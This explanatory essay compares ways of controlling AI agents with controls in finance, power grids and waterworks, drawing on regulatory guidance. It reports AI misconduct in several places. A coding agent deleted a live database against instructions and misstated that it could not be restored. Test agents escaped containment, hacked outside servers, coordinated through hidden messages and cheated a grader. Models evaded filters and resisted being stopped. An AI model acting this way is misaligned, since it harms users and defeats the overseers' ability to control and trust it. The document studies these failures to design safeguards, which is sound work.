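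Finance can learn more from these industries about limiting how often controls fail than it can teach them. The market access rule and the EU's algorithmic trading standard require pre-trade controls, but neither sets a maximum failure rate for them. A bank could set one for its refund cap and use it to decide how often to send a test refund that the cap should block. A monthly test would probably have revealed much sooner that Citigroup's control against duplicate orders had stopped working.

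### How protective devices spread the 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. Much of the spread came from equipment that was working as designed. The blackout affected about 50 million people, and some parts of the United States had no power for two days, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003).

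A protective relay watches a transmission line and disconnects it when it detects a fault, such as a tree touching the wire. Without the relay, the fault could damage the line. The commonest type divides voltage by current to get the line's apparent impedance. A fault lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance drops. The final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, explains that each relay covers three zones:

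- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line, and the relay acts on faults there without delay.
- Zone 2 covers the whole line and slightly beyond, with a short delay.
- Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line. It is slower, and serves as a backup in case another relay fails.

A heavily overloaded line can look like a distant fault. If the voltage falls by 20% while the current doubles, the apparent impedance drops to 40% of its earlier value, though nothing has touched the wire. This happened to the Sammis-Star line, a main route for power into northern Ohio. Other lines had already failed, partly because the local utility, FirstEnergy, had not kept trees away from them, and their load had moved to Sammis-Star. FirstEnergy's alarm software had also failed almost two hours earlier, and its operators did not realise how serious the situation was.

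| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | The first in a series of lines fails in northeast Ohio |
| 4:05:57 | A zone 3 relay disconnects Sammis-Star, which has no fault |
| 4:09:06 | A zone 3 relay disconnects another major Ohio line, and the flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's area jumps from 200 to 2,300 megawatts |
| 4:10:38 | The Northeast and eastern Ontario have split from the rest of the eastern grid, with too little generation of their own |
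| 4:13 | More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants have shut down |

The task force found that the Sammis-Star relay "operated as it was designed to do", as did many of the others. Each disconnection protected one line but pushed its load onto the remaining ones, where the next relay detected what looked like a fault. Generators also shut down to protect themselves. Trading firms' individual safety stops had a similar effect in the crash of May 2010.

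Grid operators had no equivalent of the trading pause that an exchange could use to break the loop. According to the task force, people cannot stop a cascade once it has started, and the zone 3 relays left operators less time in which they might have noticed and contained the problem. The industry's technical report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, concluded that after Sammis-Star failed, the protection then installed would have had difficulty stopping the cascade.

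### Planned load shedding

Utilities can limit a cascade by cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their power. Engineers choose the groups in advance, and relays disconnect them automatically when the grid's frequency or voltage falls too far. In 2003, fast automatic load shedding and enough local generation helped keep most of New England supplied.

Northeast Ohio had no system to cut demand automatically when voltage fell too low. The task force's modelling suggests that such a system might have acted by 4:09 and cut enough demand to reduce or prevent the overloads that followed. Operators could also have cut demand by hand earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* reported that investigators thought cutting demand around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the wider failure.

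The line relays and the load-shedding relays were both automatic, and both cut off people's power. But engineers had designed load shedding around what the whole grid needed, while each line relay responded only to its own readings.

Even a planned cut can have side effects. When Britain lost two large generators within moments of each other on August 9, 2019, automatic load shedding disconnected about a million customers, and the utilities restored their power within an hour. But some trains near London had shut down when the frequency fell, and many needed a technician to restart them, which left passengers stuck for hours after the grid had recovered.

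### What should happen when the agent is cut off

A kill switch for the pump agent should block its settings and revoke its access, as it would for the refund agent. The company also has to decide what the pumps do next. Suppose the tank is half full and the town uses water at its average rate:

| What the pumps do | Result |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | A pressure surge in the main, and an empty tank after six hours |
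| Stay at the agent's last setting of 800 | An overflowing tank after ten hours |
| Move gradually to 500 | The tank rises at night and falls by day, with room for both |

The safest of these is to keep pumping at a fixed rate, with the tank's level switches as a backup. The company loses the savings from pumping when electricity is cheap, but it has days to repair the agent.

A grid battery needs a different fallback, since it would soon run empty or full at a fixed setting. Stopping it immediately may be safe for the battery but bad for the grid. If 20 100-megawatt batteries use the same supplier's agent and all disconnect when it fails, the grid instantly loses 2,000 megawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Something similar happened with electricity users in July 2024, when a fault on a line in Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to their backup supplies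 and the grid suddenly lost 1,500 megawatts of demand.

The batteries could instead reduce their output evenly over 20 minutes, which would give the grid operator time to start other generators. A simple local controller should also keep responding to changes in the grid's frequency, because other equipment may depend on that response while the agent is off.

### Official guidance on AI in physical systems

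In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, joined by agencies from five other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and covers AI agents as well as older machine learning.

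Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May. The framework mentions controlling devices only as one of the things an agent's tools may do, so a water company would have to adapt it.

| | CISA and partners | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop | Require approval at important checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions |
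| Isolation | Send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way in | Run high-risk tasks in closed environments with limited access to networks and data |
| Manual operation | Be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and keep staff's manual skills | Prepare ways to take agents offline and fallbacks, and keep staff's basic skills |

CISA also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". At the waterworks, the agent may therefore suggest a chlorine dose but should have no part in the system that stops an excessive dose.

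The advice on human approval is more practical for the pumps than for the battery. The pump agent produces 96 settings a day, which an operator could review in about an hour and a half at a minute each. A battery that helps steady the grid may receive a new instruction every four seconds, or 21,600 a day. People can approve its operating range, but not each instruction. CISA itself warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

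Its advice on isolation is harder to apply, because if data can only leave the control network, an agent outside it cannot set the pumps. The company could run the agent inside the network without an internet connection, or have an operator enter the agent's recommendations. It could also build a narrow gateway that accepts one number, the flow rate, and rejects everything else. The gateway is a reasonable compromise for the pumps, where a bad number can do only limited damage, but operators should enter anything riskier themselves.

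IMDA recommends denying an agent's actions by default when the people who should approve them are unreachable. That is sensible for a payment, but denying a new pump setting leaves the old one in place, and the old one may be wrong by evening. The expiry time in the specification deals with this by moving the pumps to the fixed rate after 30 minutes.

Singapore is also gaining practical experience with robots that move among people. Smart Cities World's *Singapore to test physical AI in Punggol Digital District* describes a public testbed for robots from several operators, including DHL and Grab. The robots must meet safety standards and stay within defined operating limits.

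CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK followed with guidance on agents in general on May 1, 2026. When it announced the guidance, CISA (2026) noted that organisations were increasingly connecting agents to critical systems, and listed gaps in accountability among the risks.

### What finance can add

Finance's practice of giving each agent its own identity would help close those gaps. Many pumps and valves still take commands through old protocols such as Modbus, which in its basic form has no way to check who sent a message. The pumps' controller may be unable to distinguish the agent's commands from an operator's or an intruder's. If the gateway accepts only settings signed with the agent's key, the company can revoke that key without locking out its staff. CISA recommends part of this practice, which is to log AI decisions under an identity distinct from those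 of people and other machines. A mandate would add the permitted range, an expiry date and the name of the person responsible.

Plants already record large amounts of sensor data, which can show that the flow rose to 800 at 2 a.m. but not why. An append-only log like the one in Singapore's SAFR design would add the demand forecast and electricity price the agent used, the rule that allowed the setting and any operator's approval. After an overflow, investigators could then tell whether the forecast or the limit was wrong.

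Independent challenge is probably the most useful addition. Infrastructure companies are used to outside assessors checking their safety systems, but those checks can miss an agent that stays within its limits and still runs the pumps badly for months. A validator from outside the development team could test the agent by replaying last year's demand through a computer model of the pipes and tank. Replay works better here than it does with old complaints to a refund agent, because the model can calculate how the tank would have responded to settings nobody tried.

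Last year's records will contain few serious failures, so the validator should add some. One good test is a level sensor that sticks at 60% while the pumps run at 800 on a quiet night. The agent would receive a normal reading, the alarm that uses the same sensor would not sound, and the tank would overflow in four hours unless the separate level switch stopped the pumps.

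## What transfers to general-purpose agents

Suppose the owner of a small catering company gives a general-purpose AI agent access to her email, her company card and the code of her booking website. In one morning, the agent compares chair prices, orders 40 chairs, answers six customers and fixes a fault on the website. It takes many kinds of action, while the refund agent repeats one kind 2,000 times a day.

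### Sorting the agent's actions

The owner therefore has to apply the seven conditions to each kind of action separately. Four of them vary a lot:

| Action | Harm in a common unit? | Control point | Can it wait? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy chairs | Yes, money | Card issuer | Usually | Often, by returning them |
| Read web pages | No | Browser or network gateway | Yes | Not if the agent has given a site private data |
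| Edit a test copy of the website | No | Code repository | Yes | Yes, by restoring the earlier version |
| Change the live website or its database | No | Hosting company | Usually | Only with a separate backup |
| Email a customer | No | Mail server | Usually, for an hour or so | No |

The other three conditions depend less on the action. Unless the agent is halfway through changing the live website, stopping it is usually safe because the owner can do the work herself. She will soon know if the chairs don't arrive, but may never learn that the agent sent her customer list to a stranger. The card issuer answers to a financial regulator, while the agent's developer generally needs no licence.

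She could let the agent read pages and edit the test copy freely, let it buy things up to a spending cap, and require her approval before it changes the live website or emails someone new. She could block it from deleting the database or changing its own permissions. Reading also carries risk, because a web page can contain hidden instructions to forward her inbox. An agent reading unfamiliar pages should not also be able to open her customer records and send messages.

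IMDA published a case study of Dayos, a software company that sorted its own IT requests in a similar way. Dayos scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

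### Controls that need little change

An agent's spending is easier to control than its other actions. If the owner gives the agent a virtual card with a €500 limit, the card issuer enforces the limit even if the agent misreads her request. The limit should apply to total spending on the card, because a subscription could renew every month without ever exceeding a cap on each purchase.

Like a bank's agent, a general-purpose agent should have its own credentials, such as an email address, a user name in the code repository and a key to the website. IMDA advises people not to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves, and generally to limit its authority to a set time or a single session. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, for example, permission to edit files ends with the session.

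Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, says in IMDA's framework that its payroll agent combines these controls. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps total payments at the base salary bill plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and keeps a record. This is close to a payment mandate, but the agent also does its job without receiving the employees' bank details, which is useful because it cannot leak the most sensitive data.

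Finance's logging practices can transfer to general-purpose agents with only one change, which is to record more detail. An amount and a payee describe a payment fairly well, but a log of emails has to include the text and recipients, and a log of code changes has to include the version before each change.

### Controls that do not carry over

The owner cannot cap total harm, because a leaked customer list and a broken website can't be measured in the same unit. She can limit actions instead, for example by allowing 30 emails a day, with at most five to new addresses. That would stop an agent from sending thousands of emails in a loop, but it would still allow one email with her customer list attached.

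Outcome statistics are also weak evidence about a general-purpose agent, because its tasks vary so much. Completing 3,000 refunds without an error is evidence that an agent will handle the next refund correctly, but completing 3,000 restaurant bookings without an error is poor evidence that it can repair a database. A user would have to test the agent on each kind of task separately, and may ask for some of them only once.

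General-purpose agents have no price index to trigger a market-style halt and no exchange to enforce one. The nearest equivalent is a developer's power to cut off a model for all its customers at once. That would contain a fault shared by many agents, but it would also stop agents that were working properly, perhaps including one pumping a town's water. It would not stop copies of a model that people had downloaded and were running on their own computers.

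### How Singapore's framework compares with finance's rules

IMDA's framework is one of the few official texts written for agents in every industry. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework separates what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how freely it can decide what to do.

| Subject | Finance's trading rules | IMDA's framework |
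|---|---|---|
| Limits | Automatic checks on the price, size and number of orders | The fewest tools and the least data the task needs, with no figures |
| Where limits sit | Outside the algorithm, under the firm's control | In the system where possible, because prompts are less reliable |
| When a person decides | When a firm wants to submit an order that its controls blocked | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any others the user chooses |
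| Who answers | In the US, the chief executive certifies the controls each year | The organisation assigns responsibilities to its own teams and in contracts with suppliers |
| Force | Regulators can fine a firm | Voluntary |

IMDA's checkpoints fit a general-purpose agent better than a threshold in dollars would. Its example of unusual behaviour is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median, which a spending limit might not catch. The drawback of this flexibility is that two companies can follow the framework and set very different limits. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations don't have to follow the framework but remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

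### How often people approve a coding agent's requests

Coding agents provide the best evidence on approvals, because they ask for so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step, but reject 39% of the plans it shows them for a whole task.

To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

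Anthropic ran the same commands past its "auto mode", in which another model checks each action and blocks the risky ones:

| Who caught the dangerous command? | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Auto mode only | 800 |
| The tester only | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The true gap may be smaller, because Anthropic sells the product and the testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own code. But those two facts are unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

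People also avoid permission requests because there are so many of them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the alternative, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

These results support having few approval breakpoints, each covering a whole plan. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so the results don't support using it in place of hard limits. Fixed rules should block the dangerous actions that can be spelled out in advance, such as deleting a live database, and a model can check the rest. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

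### The agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission. It then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly told him that he could not restore it.

Separate credentials would have prevented the deletion. Lemkin's instruction was a limit in the prompt, and the agent could still delete the data. A key that worked only on a test copy would have made the instruction unnecessary. Replit's chief executive said afterwards that the company was separating test databases from live ones. A size limit would also have helped. A database can block any command that deletes more than, say, 100 records, just as a broker blocks an order that is too large.

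A spending cap would not have stopped the deletion, because it cost no money. A kill switch would probably have been too slow for a command that takes seconds. The backup limited the damage, which is a reason to keep one that the agent cannot reach.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which led US banks to restrict their own agents, began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers, with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

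The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents had learned during training to make Artifactory send requests on their behalf. They also left messages for one another in Artifactory.

| Date | Event |
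|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet through Artifactory |
| July 4 | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt Artifactory, and agents get back online and restart their message board |
| July 10 | An agent shares 14 Hugging Face credentials that it found exposed online |
| July 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
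| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

The agents were looking for answers to the test. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune (2026).

A limit on repeated attempts, like the EU's throttle on trading strategies, would probably have helped most. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that caused most of the trouble also used a very large amount of reasoning. A cap on effort per task, with an acceptable way to give up, would have stopped many of them before they tried something riskier.

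A controlled restart would have helped too. An OpenAI team had seen the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand how significant these were. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing. Knight Capital's engineers likewise changed their system before they understood the fault.

Other controls would have done less:

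- **Narrow credentials** would have slowed the agents inside OpenAI, but outside it they used other people's credentials and previously unknown flaws.
- **Approvals** would have failed because the agents went around the controls and had no reason to ask.
- **A kill switch** could not help while nobody with the authority to use it knew what was happening.
- **A spending cap** was irrelevant.
- **Outcome statistics** could have misled, because OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had found the text. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating.

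Logs helped Hugging Face reconstruct more than 17,000 events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The agents escaped through Artifactory, which should have been a control point. A capable agent may search its controls for flaws, which a trading algorithm does not do with its pre-trade controls. An agent's control points therefore have to withstand attack as well as catch mistakes.

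### What a 35-second stop covers

OpenAI had another escape on September 20, when a research model got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

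OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the company's protections during research, use by its own staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that this system covers every job in its research infrastructure that runs a model, and that it is built to stop the models' output if the system itself fails. Stopping automatically is a sensible default for research, where an interruption wastes time and money but doesn't cut off an essential service such as a town's water supply.

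The 35 seconds start when someone, or an automatic rule, decides to stop the job. The events that Hugging Face reconstructed came from a weekend of activity, which is about six a minute over 48 hours. At that pace, the time before the decision matters far more than the time after it:

| Period | Events |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 3 or 4 |
| 18 minutes, the time to raise and acknowledge September's alert | About 110 |
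| 2 hours and 48 minutes, the time until the manual stop | About 1,000 |
| 8 days, from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to OpenAI's alert | About 69,000 |

Stopping a model's output blocks new actions, which is only one of the eight steps in stopping an agent safely. It does not recall a message, cancel a stolen password or remove a program that the agent has started on another company's server. OpenAI describes Control Room as a system for its research infrastructure, so the 35-second figure does not necessarily apply to the agents its customers use. The September failure is a good reason to test the system regularly, as EU trading firms must do with their kill functions. In tests, some models have acted to avoid being stopped, a problem that people writing trading rules never had to consider.

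### The EU's requirement for a stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to give the people overseeing them a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. An amendment agreed in 2026 postponed the requirement from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is August 2, 2028.

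Article 14's requirement that a system halt in a safe state improves on the EU's kill function for trading, which only has to cancel orders. It would rule out a stop that left the pumps running at a dangerous rate. But Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt. It also may not apply to the caterer's agent, since ordering chairs and answering customers are not high-risk uses, though it probably would if she used the same agent to screen job applicants.

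### Who could supervise general-purpose agents

Developers, platforms, insurers and the state could each do part of a financial regulator's job for general-purpose agents.

Developers know their models best and can stop them for every customer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a major training run, and OpenAI wants to build voluntary standards with other leading developers, with or without government support. However, developers would then be supervising themselves. OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model that reaches its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but this commitment is voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Developers also disagree about when to slow down. OpenAI announced new monitoring only days after Anthropic had argued that its own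 safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Platforms, meaning the websites, banks and hosting companies where agents act, can already block agents without waiting for a law. TechSpot reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's. But Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so customers cannot easily tell whether the blocks are meant to protect them or Amazon's sales. A platform also sees only what happens on its own systems. When Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion, it did not know which model was behind it.

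The insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered, which gave factory owners a financial reason to pass inspection. An insurer could likewise ask the caterer for a spending cap and a separate backup before covering her agent. To set a price, though, it would need data on past losses, and there is little so far. A fault in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims in the same week, and some insurers have responded by excluding generative AI from standard policies.

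Only the state can compel all the others to act. In August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). But governments are slow, struggle to hire people who understand the newest models, and have little power outside their borders. A law requiring a kill switch would also have to define what counts as stopping an agent whose effects have spread to other companies.

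The strongest argument for state involvement is that companies may not disclose problems in time. In June, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, and the authorities learned of it only in September. Requiring companies to report such incidents within days would be a practical first step, because it needs neither a common unit of harm nor a single control point.
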